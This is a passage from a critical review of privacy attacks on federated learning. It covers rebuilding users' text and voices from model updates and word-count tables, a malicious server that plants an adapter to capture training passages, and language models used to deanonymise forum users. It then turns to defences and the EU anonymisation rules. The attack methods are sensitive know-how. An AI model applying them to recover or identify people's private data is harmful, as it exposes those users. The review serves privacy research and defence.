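When a word repeats, the same pair counts can fit more than one text. For example, "Ana owes Ben money and Cal owes Dee money" contains the pairs "Ana owes", "owes Ben", "Ben money", "money and", "and Cal", "Cal owes", "owes Dee" and "Dee money". Either "Ben" or "Dee" can follow "Ana owes", so the same eight pairs also form "Ana owes Dee money and Cal owes Ben money". An attacker with these counts knows that there are two debts and who owes money, but not to whom. Counts of three-word sequences would distinguish the two texts, because "Ana owes Ben" occurs in only one of them.

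Repeating words does not always prevent a user's text from being reconstructed from counts of its word pairs. Gallé, a researcher at NAVER Labs Europe, uses the line "rose is a rose is a rose", which has only three different pairs, each occurring twice. Once the first word is known, there is only one way to arrange all six pairs into a line.

Mathematicians describe rebuilding a text from its word-pair counts as finding a route through a graph. Each word is a point, and each pair is an arrow from one word to the next. Any route that uses every arrow exactly as many times as its pair was counted is a possible text. For longer sequences, the points are overlapping runs of words, and the graph is called a de Bruijn graph, which geneticists use to assemble DNA from short fragments. The number of routes grows extremely fast as words repeat, so an attacker usually cannot tell which complete text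 is the original.

A table of word-sequence counts can often be pieced together into more than one text, but any passage that appears in every possible version must have been in the original. Gallé and Tealdi (2015) developed a method for finding these passages and tested it on books from Project Gutenberg. Using counts of five-word sequences, they recovered passages that averaged 55 words, with the longest running to 650, about a page. Leaving out rare sequences, a common precaution, made little difference. Adding a small number of invented sequences to the table broke up the recoverable passages without making the counts much less useful for building a language model.

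Other researchers measure privacy by the number of possible texts, and would release the counts only if at least, say, six texts fit them. Bals, van Krieken and colleagues (2025), in *When is String Reconstruction using de Bruijn Graphs Hard?*, study an attacker who also knows roughly where in the text each sequence belongs. They prove that finding a text that fits such hints is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but they also give a method that is fast when the hints are precise enough. The hardness result offers little protection for a text message, because it concerns the worst cases among long texts. A short message has few possible orders, and ordinary knowledge of the language narrows them further.

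*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack on search systems that hide documents from users without permission. The attackers first work out which short sequences occur in the hidden documents, then join them into a graph. They recover the original text where the graph has only one path. Where it branches, they take a long, plausible path, which may be wrong but is enough for an attacker who only wants plausible text.

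Reconstruction may be unnecessary for short messages. The sentences that Gboard's model trained on averaged about four words, so a table of sequences of up to five words would list many of them whole. A phone's own table is therefore nearly as revealing as its messages. The risk is lower when a server sees only the sum of many phones' tables, because sentences from different people share words, which makes it harder to tell which sequences belong to the same sentence. But a sequence that only one person typed remains in the sum unless something removes it.

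### What a fixed vocabulary hides

A model with a fixed dictionary cannot leak a word that is not in it. All such words are replaced by the same "unknown" token, so the gradient shows at most how many there were and roughly where they fell. If "Okonkwo" is missing from the dictionary, "call Dr Okonkwo about the biopsy" becomes "call Dr [unknown] about the biopsy". Most passwords and account numbers are hidden in the same way. Suliman and Leith compare this replacement to redaction and suggest that the choice of dictionary deserves more attention as a privacy measure.

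This protection is incidental and incomplete. Engineers choose the list to give good keyboard suggestions, so a common first name, a disease or a drug stays in if enough people type it. In the example, the surname is gone but the doctor and the biopsy remain, and someone who knows the typist may be able to work out the rest.

The unknown token hides little in models that read pieces of words, because their vocabularies contain fragments and single characters that can spell almost anything, including a phone number. Suliman and Leith expected a model working one character at a time to be harder to attack, because the set of letters in a message reveals much less than the set of words. That is true of the sign test, but word pieces are much more distinctive than letters. The sentences that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered from old Enron emails, using a word-piece model, included names, phone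 numbers and a street address.

Google's systems for finding new words collect the words that the unknown token hides, so any protection for those words has to come from the noise and encryption applied to them separately.

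## Experiments that rebuild words from one person's update

An update depends on a person's words, but how much text an attacker can recover from it has to be measured by experiment. It varies with the model, the amount of text and how the participant trains. In most of the experiments, researchers act as an honest-but-curious server. They train a model on some text, keep only the resulting gradient or change in weights, and try to rebuild the text from it.

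### Text messages and the Gboard model

Suliman and Leith ran the test that most closely resembles a phone keyboard. They trained the next-word model they had extracted from the Gboard app on American English text messages. Each message was four words long, to match the average sentence in Gboard's own training, and each simulated phone held between 16 and 256 messages. The attacker had the model's design and its weights before and after training on one user's messages, all of which are available to a server that runs plain federated learning.

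Recovering the words was the easy part, because the sign test on the output biases gives the attacker a list of them. Suliman and Leith scored the list with the F1 measure, which combines the share of listed words that the user typed with the share of typed words that were on the list. The score stayed high for every amount of text they tested, after one training step or many, and whether the phone trained on all its messages at once or in batches of 32. It could not reach the maximum because the dictionary lacked some of the names and slang in the messages.

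The attacker uses the updated model to find the order of the words, because training has made it slightly better at continuing the messages it was just trained on. The attacker gives the model the start-of-sentence token and one recovered word, then repeatedly adds the most likely next word from the recovered list until the sentence is complete. Doing this once for each recovered word produces far more sentences than the user wrote.

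The attacker then has to pick out the real sentences, and does so by comparing how improbable each one is under the old model and the new one. A sentence's improbability score is the sum of the negative logarithms of its words' probabilities. Suppose "are you coming tonight" scores 20 under the old model and 12 under the new one, a fall of 40%, while "coming are you late" goes from 30 to 29, a fall of 3%. "Are you coming tonight" is much more likely to have been in the training text. The attacker ranks the sentences by percentage fall and keeps as many as there were messages, a number that would be available to the server from the averaging step.

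The rebuilt sentences improved as the phone made more passes over its messages, from 50 to 100 to 1,000, because a model that trains longer on the same text comes closer to memorising it. That favours the attacker more than real training would, as a phone is unlikely to make 1,000 passes overnight. But Suliman and Leith also found a way to use an update from a single step. The attacker exaggerates it:

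exaggerated weights = new weights + s × (new weights − old weights)

This has the same effect as the phone taking a step 1 + s times as long. It sometimes produced high-quality sentences, but less reliably than many passes did.

Suliman and Leith then had the simulated phone add random noise in one of two places. When the phone added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or more at every training step, the score fell sharply, because the noise flipped the signs for words that nobody had typed. In a test with 256 messages and 1,000 passes, the attack listed about 600 words, of which about 300 had been typed. But the typed words had much larger changes than the false ones, so once the attacker threw out the small changes, the results were close to those without noise for standard deviations up to 0.1.

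Noise that the phone added once, to the finished weights, disrupted the attack more. At 0.01 or above, it ruined the word list even after filtering. When the phone had taken only one training step, the attack still worked with noise of up to about 0.0001. That limit makes sense because a single step in the paper's one-sentence example moved each typed word's bias by about 0.001, so noise of that size would be as large as the signal.

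The two sets of figures look far apart but use different scales. Noise inside training is multiplied by the learning rate, which was 0.001. With 256 messages in batches of 32, 1,000 passes make 8,000 steps, and noise of 0.1 at each step adds up to roughly 0.009 in the finished weights, just under the level that defeated the attack when the phone added it once. (Suliman and Leith give 0.018, from a formula that multiplies the passes by the batch size where it should use the number of batches.)

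Suliman and Leith report that small amounts of noise added on the phone failed to stop the attack, and that amounts large enough to stop it made the model useless. They conclude that noise on the phone, and differential privacy with it, is not an effective defence. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the simulated phone did not cap the size of its update before adding noise. Differential privacy requires that cap, so the noise levels tested correspond to no formal guarantee. Their other objection is stronger. In most federated systems, the server adds the noise after the updates arrive, so the noise cannot hide an update from the server.

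### From matching gradients to testing words

The usual method before this, a 2019 attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), came from work on images. It starts from a random input, computes the gradient that input would produce, and keeps adjusting the input until its gradient matches the one the participant sent. This works for images because a pixel can change by small amounts, but there is no word halfway between "cow" and "doing". When Suliman and Leith ran DLG on the Gboard model, "how are you" came back as "how are venue" after 1,000 rounds of adjustment, and "where are you going" came back as "haha where are Tell van".

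Later attacks tried to make up for this in different ways. TAG changed how DLG compares gradients, and Suliman and Leith report that it generally recovered no more than half the words. FILM, by Gupta and colleagues, started with the words that the embedding gradient reveals and used GPT-2's tendency to memorise its training text to put them in order. LAMP alternated small adjustments with random changes to the words, and favoured results that a language model scored as fluent. GRAB dealt with dropout, a feature of real training that randomly switches off parts of the network at each step and so adds noise to the gradient.

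*DAGER* removed the need for matching, because its plane test works without a language model to judge what sounds natural and without a guess at the whole text. On GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, an older Google model, it rebuilt batches of up to 128 sentences with ROUGE scores above 99%. It was also 20 times faster than earlier attacks at the same batch size. ROUGE scores, also used below, measure overlap between the rebuilt text and the original. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

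Shrikanth and colleagues point out that attacks on single gradients still lose accuracy as the batch grows. *SOMP* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the gradient as a mixture of several texts and separating them. It improved on earlier attacks most for long texts and larger batches.

### Rebuilding text from noisy gradients

DAGER's test is exact, so small changes to the gradient can defeat it. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest noise they tried reduced DAGER's score to zero, as did storing the gradient in 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Judged by DAGER alone, a trace of noise would seem to be enough protection.

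Their own attack, TIGER, uses the same plane but measures a vector's distance from it instead of testing whether the vector lies on it. In the three-number example from the earlier explanation of the plane test, the wrong word's vector (2, 1, 4) is about 0.41 from the plane, and real words lie on it. If noise tilts the plane so that real words end up 0.02 away, they fail a strict test but are still by far the closest. TIGER starts from a random vector and moves it step by step to reduce its distance from the planes in the model's first 15 layers, then picks the vocabulary word with the most similar vector. It makes 500 attempts of 3,000 steps each and keeps the best.

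The attacker must know the model, its weights, the number of passages in the batch and the length of each. Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia and ten batches per setting. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores in percent. The noise is the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient.

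| Noise | 1 passage | 2 passages | 4 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.00005 | 95.9 | 63.6 | 54.9 | 39.7 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Kalikman and colleagues stress that TIGER still scores above 70% under the strongest noise, but it does so only for a single passage of 16 tokens. With eight passages the score is 19%, and part of that is probably due to chance, because any two English texts share words such as "the". In their tests on a second model, LAMP scored between 6% and 23%, and noise hardly changed its results, which suggests many of its matches were accidental.

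They chose the range of noise by fine-tuning Gemma and testing it on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely changed until the noise passed 0.01, but the attack experiments stop at 0.001. A participant could therefore add ten times the most noise used in those experiments, with little loss of accuracy on those questions. Nobody has shown that TIGER recovers anything at that level, and the downward trend in the table suggests it would do badly on more than one passage. They also added the noise without capping the size of the gradient, so, as in the Gboard tests, it carries no formal guarantee.

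The second model, EmbeddingGemma, turns text into vectors for search. It uses the words on both sides to interpret each word, so an attacker has to recover all the words together instead of from left to right. TIGER scored 91% on one passage of 16 tokens and 60% on a batch of 16 such passages. Noise of 0.00001 reduced the batch score to 22%, about the same as LAMP. On a single passage of 256 tokens without noise, TIGER recovered 64.5% of the words but little of their order, scoring only 26.5% on ROUGE-L.

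### Adapters

Organisations that fine-tune a large model together usually freeze the original weights and train small add-on blocks called adapters, which requires much less computing and far smaller uploads. Researchers expected adapters to leak less because their updates contain fewer numbers and a frozen attention layer produces none of the gradients that DAGER needs.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, found a different leak in adapters that compress each token's vector through a narrow layer and then expand it. Each neuron in the narrow layer multiplies its input by a row of weights, adds a bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If only one input vector x activates the neuron, the gradient for its weights is g × x and the gradient for its bias is g, where g depends on the error. Dividing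 the first by the second gives x, so the attacker does not need to know g in advance. For example, if x is (2, 1, 3) and g is −0.4, the weight gradient is (−0.8, −0.4, −1.2) and the bias gradient is −0.4, and the division returns (2, 1, 3).

When several tokens activate the same neuron, the division gives a weighted average of their vectors. Much as in DAGER, the attacker then checks which vocabulary words have vectors that can be built by combining the averages from all the neurons. This gives an unordered list of words. In the second stage, the attacker strings these words into candidate sentences, dropping any that repeat a word, break the grammar or make no sense, and tests the rest against the gradient of an adapter deeper in the model.

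The attack, called UTR, needs one participant's gradient and full knowledge of the frozen model. Chen and colleagues tested it on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using example sentences from linguistics and two sets of film reviews. With up to eight sentences per batch, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were at least 99% for every model and dataset. On Qwen, both were 100% even with 128 sentences per batch. On GPT-2 Large, the attack still worked on batches of 128 linguistics sentences, but it scored zero on both sets of reviews once the batch reached 64.

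Chen and colleagues attribute that failure to the way GPT models read text from left to right, but Qwen reads the same way. Their own analysis gives a better explanation, which is that the attacker can recover at most as many distinct tokens as the narrow layer has neurons. In these tests the layer was half as wide as the model, so it had 640 neurons for GPT-2 Large and 1,792 for Qwen. A batch of 64 reviews could easily contain more than 640 different tokens. In 1,280 further trials with batches of up to 256 sentences, the number of tokens recovered levelled off just below the number of neurons. This limit suggests using narrower adapters as a simple precaution, and adapters four or eight times narrower than the model did leak markedly less.

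Other parts of the paper are weaker. Chen and colleagues say that DAGER "fails completely" when the model is frozen, but in their table it scores perfectly on single sentences with BERT and GPT-2, and zero only with Qwen. They also say they wrote their own version of DAGER because its code was not public, but the DAGER paper links to it. UTR would not apply directly to LoRA, a widely used alternative that trains two thin matrices alongside a frozen layer.

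Chen and colleagues tested two defences. Discarding the smallest 90% of the gradient's entries still let the attacker recover about 60% to 65% of the text, and discarding 99% let it recover about a quarter. Capping the gradient and adding noise worked better. The attack succeeded completely at a noise multiplier (the noise relative to the cap) of 0.01 and failed at 3. For a multiplier of 1.5, the paper's text reports 0% success, but its table shows about 15% on two of the three models. They also found that noise this strong made the model unusable. In their set-up the server is both the attacker and the party that adds the noise, so the test is more informative about someone who intercepts the noised result than about the server's operator.

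### Voices

A speech model's update can reveal who is speaking as well as what they said. In *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2023) trained a small model to recognise ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". A simulated device computed a gradient from a single one-second recording and sent it. As in the image attacks, an attacker can calculate the correct label, which here is the spoken command, directly from the gradient.

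To recover the voice, the attack adapts the matching method, which suits sound better than text because sound varies continuously. Speech models usually take features computed from the audio, so the attack first rebuilds the features and then turns them into a waveform. The results depended heavily on which features the model used. Mel-spectrograms chart how strong the sound is at each pitch over time, and MFCCs condense that chart further. Over 400 recordings, a separate speaker-verification program judged the rebuilt and original audio to come from the same person 90.5% of the time with mel-spectrograms and 2.5% of the time with MFCCs. The rebuilt audio scored 0.80 and 0.43, respectively, on an intelligibility scale where 1 is best.

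The attacker could rebuild intelligible speech from the true MFCC features, with a score of 0.79, but the search for those features failed. Their values vary widely and magnify small errors. A better search might find them, so the MFCC result is only weak evidence of privacy.

According to Li and colleagues, the closest earlier work is by Dang and colleagues, who showed in 2021 how to infer a speaker's identity from the gradients of a full speech recogniser by rebuilding the speech features. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models in a federated learning framework*, identified speakers without rebuilding any sound. They took speech models that had been adapted to individual speakers, ran each on the same fixed set of recordings, and used the pattern of its responses to identify the speaker. On recordings of TED talks,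 the equal error rate, where the rates of false matches and missed matches are the same, was 1% to 2%.

An attacker may be able to learn a speaker's traits without knowing exactly who is speaking. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) inferred gender, age, accent, emotion and dysarthria (a speech impairment often caused by neurological illness) from the changes in a model's weights alone. Accent was the easiest to infer reliably, and it leaked from all three speech models they used, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. Traits that were rare or missing in a model's original training data were more exposed, probably because the model had to change more to fit them. If so, updates would reveal the most about people whose speech the model handles worst.

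None of these four experiments recovered a dictated sentence, but in principle an update exposes the words as well. Whisper, for instance, transcribes speech by predicting one token after another, and the relation between output biases and word counts holds for any model that scores a vocabulary this way. In "Hey Google" detection the words are known in advance, so an update could reveal the speaker's voice rather than the words.

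### When the server tampers with the model

A malicious server can design the model so that a user's update stores their text in a form that is easy to recover, though a participant who inspects the model may notice. By 2022, the Decepticons attack had shown that a server could extract accurate text from language model updates this way.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, hide the attack in an adapter next to the model's embedding layer. They set its weights so that, as far as possible, each training passage activates its own neuron and each neuron changes at most once during the round. As in UTR, the attacker then divides each neuron's weight change by its bias change to recover the passage that activated it. Most fine-tuning uses optimisers such as AdamW, which mix gradients from earlier steps into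 later updates. A neuron that changes only once avoids this problem because it has no earlier gradients to mix in.

The trap does not harm the model's performance because it adds the same amount to every number in a token's vector, and the next operation subtracts the average, which removes the addition. GPT-2 classified news articles with 84% to 85% accuracy with or without the trap.

In the main tests, ten participants each trained on 800 passages, in 16 steps of 50, and the attacker tried to recover one participant's passages. It recovered 53% to 80% of them, depending on the model and the data. The recovered passages were nearly perfect with a simple optimiser and garbled but readable with AdamW. One AdamW reconstruction, of a sentence about a singer's career break, began "Beyoncy announced several hiatus beside hers music career". The method also worked on medical questions and answers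 drawn from clinical notes.

The attacker needs sample text that resembles the target's to prepare the attack. When Shi and colleagues prepared it with general encyclopedia questions and tested it on consumer health questions, recovery fell to 25% with the simple optimiser and 47% with AdamW. The attack also worked when the server saw only the sum of the participants' updates, as it does under secure aggregation.

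The participant would see no drop in quality, but someone who knew what to look for could find identical rows of weights in the adapter's output layer, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. On a phone, where the operator also writes the app, nobody can check for this unless outside experts examine the models that the server sends.

### How far the laboratory is from practice

The table lists the assumptions of each main experiment. Every attacker also had the model and, except in the last row, one participant's update or gradient.

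| Experiment | Model | Text or speech behind the update | What else the attacker needs | Best and worst results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suliman and Leith | Gboard's next-word model | 16 to 256 messages of four words | Number of messages | Most dictionary words recovered; sentences best after many passes |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2, LLaMA-2, BERT | Up to 128 sentences | Nothing | Above 99% at best; zero with slight noise in later tests |
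| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 1 to 8 passages of 16 tokens | Number and length of passages | 99% without noise; 19% for 8 passages with most noise |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 Large, Qwen2.5-7B with adapters | Up to 128 sentences | Adapter after the embedding layer | 100%; zero when the text exceeded the adapter's capacity |
| Li and colleagues | Recogniser for ten commands | One recording of one second | Nothing | Speaker matched in 90.5% or 2.5% of cases, depending on features |
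| Shi and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2, Llama 3.2 | 800 passages | Control of the adapter; similar sample text | 53% to 80% of passages |

Only the Gboard experiment comes near the amount of text a phone trains on. Its largest test used 1,024 words, and an average Gboard phone in 2018 processed about 1,600. The sign test should still find the words at that size, but recovering the sentences is less certain. Suliman and Leith got their best reconstructions after many more passes than a phone would make, and exaggerating a single step worked only some of the time.

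The newer attacks on large models mostly use the gradient from a single training step, whereas federated averaging combines many steps into one update. *DAGER* can handle several steps, but the tests behind the headline scores for TIGER and UTR used only one. The text was also short, at most 128 tokens in TIGER's tests on Gemma. An attack with these limits could not recover the messages from a phone that trains on a few hundred of them, but it could recover notes from a clinic that sends an update after every small batch.

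The observer must also obtain one user's individual update. Google's servers still received Gboard updates individually in 2022, but secure aggregation has since hidden them for some models, and in the 2026 design the phone sends no update at all. Gboard users were therefore at risk of this attack for several years, from Google or an intruder on its servers, but their risk is lower now. Nobody has published evidence that anyone used the attack on them.

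Apple's phones add noise to each update before sending it. The experiments show that the protection this gives depends on the amount of noise. Small amounts stopped the DAGER attack but not TIGER, and filtering removed much of the noise in the Gboard tests.

The 2026 attacks fit a few organisations fine-tuning a large model much better than phones. Hospitals or law firms may well use adapters and small batches, the server knows which participant sent which update, and a single passage can be highly sensitive. Under plain averaging, each organisation should assume that whoever runs the server could read at least some of its training text.

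### Replacing the words before training

If noise damages the model and pruning does not protect the text, a participant can change the text. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace every token with another before training begins, so even an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly recovers the wrong words.

GHOST replaces each token with one that means something different to a reader but that the model processes similarly. For each token, it takes the 70 tokens with the closest vectors and removes those likely to be related in meaning, such as other forms of the same word ("went" for "go"). If none are left, it widens the search. From the rest, it chooses those that keep the model's internal values, layer by layer, closest to what the original sentence would have produced. It turned "The compromise apparently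 ends six months of stalled negotiations" into "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Ten volunteers rated 50 such pairs for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.43.

Feng and colleagues tried five attacks, including LAMP, GRAB and DAGER, on one sentence at a time, which is the easiest case for an attacker. Without a defence, DAGER recovered every word of the Enron emails from GPT-2's gradient and 90% from Llama 3.1's. With the GHOST defence, it recovered 4% and 8% respectively. The researchers write in their introduction that the strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, which their tables contradict. Still, 8% is low, and some of those matches will be due to chance.

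They also considered an attacker who knows how GHOST works and has recovered the substitute text exactly. This attacker can list all the tokens each substitute might stand for and pick the most likely, or train a language model to translate the substitutes back into ordinary text. Across all the data, the best of these attempts recovered 29% of the words. This is a real leak, though not enough to give readable sentences, and a stronger language model might recover more.

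The comparison with other defences is less convincing. Deleting a random 99% of the gradient's entries made no difference to DAGER in their tests, which is odd for an attack that depends on exact relations between those entries. The success of a similar attack by Chen and colleagues fell by about three-quarters when they removed 99%, though they removed the smallest entries.

The protection reduces accuracy. A BERT model classified 92% of film reviews correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, but 82% after training on the substitutes. One of the nine classifiers dropped from 94% to 69%, and another only from 94% to 92%. Models that write text also got worse. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between (lower is better), rose on Enron emails from 6.5 to 11 for Llama 3 and from 11 to 19 for GPT-2. On news articles, it rose from less than 4 to 59 for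 the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

Feng and colleagues call these results comparable to ordinary training, partly because the models did far worse before any fine-tuning. Those starting figures are not credible, because they give the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 a perplexity of over 7 million on the emails, while guessing uniformly at random among its 32,000 tokens would give 32,000. It is therefore hard to tell how much the models learned from the substitute text.

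This defence would be especially hard to use for a phone keyboard. A classifier needs only the general meaning of a sentence, which the substitutes partly keep, but a keyboard has to learn which word comes next. If a phone trains on "discouraged tensions" in place of "stalled negotiations", the model learns to suggest the wrong words. The phone would also have to run the model many times on each sentence to choose the substitutes before it could start training.

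## What removing names and identifiers does not hide

Companies usually promise to remove whatever identifies the user, which is simpler than replacing every word. This is called de-identification, but the term covers several steps that protect different things.

A server can strip the account number, device identifiers and network address from an upload. Google and Apple both say they do this after an upload arrives. Anyone who reads the stored upload later cannot look up the sender, but the update or count is unchanged, so it still reveals the same words.

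Software can also edit the text before training, so that "call Dr Okonkwo on 555 0142 about the biopsy" becomes "call [name] on [number] about the biopsy". The update then cannot reveal the name or number, because the phone never trained on them, but it can still reveal the biopsy.

Finally, a server can add together many people's contributions and keep only the total. A word that 40 people typed is then not linked to any one of them. But if the text was not edited first, the total still contains any names that people typed. If the text was edited but not combined with other people's, it still reaches the server as one person's upload.

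### The AOL searches

In August 2006 AOL, an American internet company, posted about 20 million web searches on its research site. They came from 658,000 subscribers, according to UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006). AOL had replaced each subscriber's name with a number but left the searches as people had typed them.

In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced one of these people for the New York Times. User 4417749 had made hundreds of searches over three months, on subjects such as "numb fingers" and "60 single men". Searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a subdivision in the same county, and several people with the surname Arnold led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She recognised the searches when a reporter read some to her. AOL withdrew the file and apologised, according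 to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*.

The reporters identified one person, so the case does not show how many of the 658,000 they could have found. A search for a landscaper in Lilburn could have come from anyone in the town, but the number linked it to the person's other searches, which made the identification possible.

The phone computes an update from one person's text, so all the words an attacker recovers from it are already linked, even without a number like that. An average Gboard update in 2018 used about 400 sentences, roughly as much text as Arnold's searches. Search logs are probably more revealing, though, because people type place names and surnames into search engines more often than into messages.

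### Matching text to its author

Writing style can identify a person even when the subject matter does not. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues compared blogs by 100,000 authors, using features such as punctuation and the frequency of common words. Their program picked the right author for about one anonymous text in five. When it was allowed to give no answer, more than 80% of the answers it gave were right, but it identified only half as many authors.

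Language models can identify people from the content of their writing as well as its style. In one test from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles, but kept employers, interests and demographic details. A second model with web search then tried to name the person, for $1 to $4 per profile.

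The other tests compared two sets of profiles without web search. In the largest, the attacker started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's account among 89,000 Hacker News users. A model summarised each user's posts, and software turned the summaries into vectors and picked the 100 closest to the LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the best of these, and a stronger one checked the match and gave a confidence score, so the attacker could ignore doubtful matches.

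For each test, the table gives precision, the share of the attacker's answers that were right, and recall, the share of people in the test whom the attacker correctly identified.

| Test | People to identify | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News posts, with web search | 338 | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Interviews with scientists, with web search | 33 | Anyone on the web | 27% | 82% |
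| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit comments about films, split by forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |
| Reddit comments, split by date with a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |

Most of the gain came from the model's reasoning. In the LinkedIn test, an older matching method first used on Netflix ratings had 0.1% recall at 99% precision. Vector search alone reached 4.4%, and adding the reasoning models raised recall to 45.1%.

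The interviews are the best test of editing names out of text, because Anthropic partly redacted them before publication and the scientists had not chosen to be identifiable. An earlier attack on the same collection identified 6 of the 24 scientists it tried, or 25%. Lermen and colleagues report 50% more matches, but they tried more people, so their success rate was nearly the same, at 27%. They checked the matches by hand and could not be sure that all of them were right.

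In the film test, the attacker's success depended heavily on the amount of text. The attacker had only a list of films for each user, with a date and an estimated rating for each film. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The results for Hacker News are probably too high for people who want to stay hidden, since everyone in those tests had publicly linked their account to their real name. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a careful attacker would be wrong no more often with other people. That depends on the person being among the candidates, which the tests in the last three rows guaranteed. If the person is not among them, any match the attacker makes is wrong.

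Larger candidate pools gave less protection than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would still be about 27% with 100 million candidates, though that is far beyond any number tested. The tests used models from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### From an update to a person

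None of these attackers started from an update. An attacker who does must obtain one person's update, recover words from it, and match those words to someone, losing information at each stage.

The loss is smallest when a few organisations fine-tune a large model on small batches. Attacks in that setting recovered nearly perfect text, so an attacker would have about as much to work with as Lermen and colleagues had. Removing names beforehand would help, but the scientists' interviews suggest that it would not protect everyone.

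From an older keyboard's update, the attacker would get a fairly complete list of words and some uncertain sentences. The list can still include an employer, an illness and a hobby, much like the lists of films. The fixed dictionary would hide some of the most useful clues, probably including "Lilburn". The attacker would also learn little about the user's writing style, because the output biases give the least precise counts for very common words, which style analysis relies on most.

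A company that runs a keyboard may also run its users' email, search engine or app store. Those records would be far better for matching than LinkedIn profiles, so an attacker with access to them may not need to search the public web.

Adding up word counts over many people removes the link between one person's words, so an attacker can no longer tell that the person who typed "biopsy" also typed the name of a small firm. But a single rare word can still help identify who typed it. If 500 phones contribute to a total and the name of a rare disease is counted once, someone who knows that a neighbour with the disease took part can guess who typed it. A surname that only one family uses, or the name of a short street, narrows the search even without such knowledge. This risk matters most for systems that look for new words.

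### Voices

A recording still contains the speaker's voice after the account number is deleted. Google says it does not link donated Gboard recordings to the donor's account, but anyone with another recording of the same person could try to match the two. The speaker-matching experiment by Tomashenko and colleagues showed that updates carry this risk too.

Voice anonymisation software replaces the speaker's voice with an artificial one and keeps the words. An equal error rate near 50% would mean that a program for matching recordings to speakers was only guessing, but the measured rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public evaluations that began in 2020, an ordinary matching program could not reliably match some anonymised recordings, but they were much easier to match after the attacker retrained it on speech from the same software.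 A high error rate against an attacker who does not know about the software is therefore weak evidence that the speaker's identity is hidden.

Even perfect voice anonymisation would leave the words, which an attacker could transcribe and match like any other text. If a phone anonymised recordings before training on them, its update would reflect the artificial voice. The model would probably then learn less about real accents and speech impairments, which are among the things developers most want from users' recordings.

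### The legal test in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data. Pseudonymised data has a code in place of the name, as the AOL searches did, and it is still personal data for anyone who can trace the code back to the person.

Whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A method of identification does not count if it is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. Identifying someone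 means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, so an attacker can identify a person without learning their name.

The cost part of the test is becoming harder for companies to rely on. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper, and a cost of a few dollars per profile is hard to call disproportionate. The draft also warns companies against arguing that nobody would want to identify the users. Depending on the case, they may have to consider rogue employees, intelligence agencies and criminals, as well as the staff who normally handle the data.

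Under the draft, companies may assume that people will generally obey the law unless there is evidence that they won't, but a ban in a contract can only support technical protections. The EDPB has already had to consider how much weight contracts should carry in the case of Google's search data, which EU competition rules require Google to share with rival search engines. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts while calling the data on users' clicks highly unique. In the letter, the board's chair, Talus (2026), says that the proposed measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other cases.

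In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case, EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. It had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) made three points that matter here:

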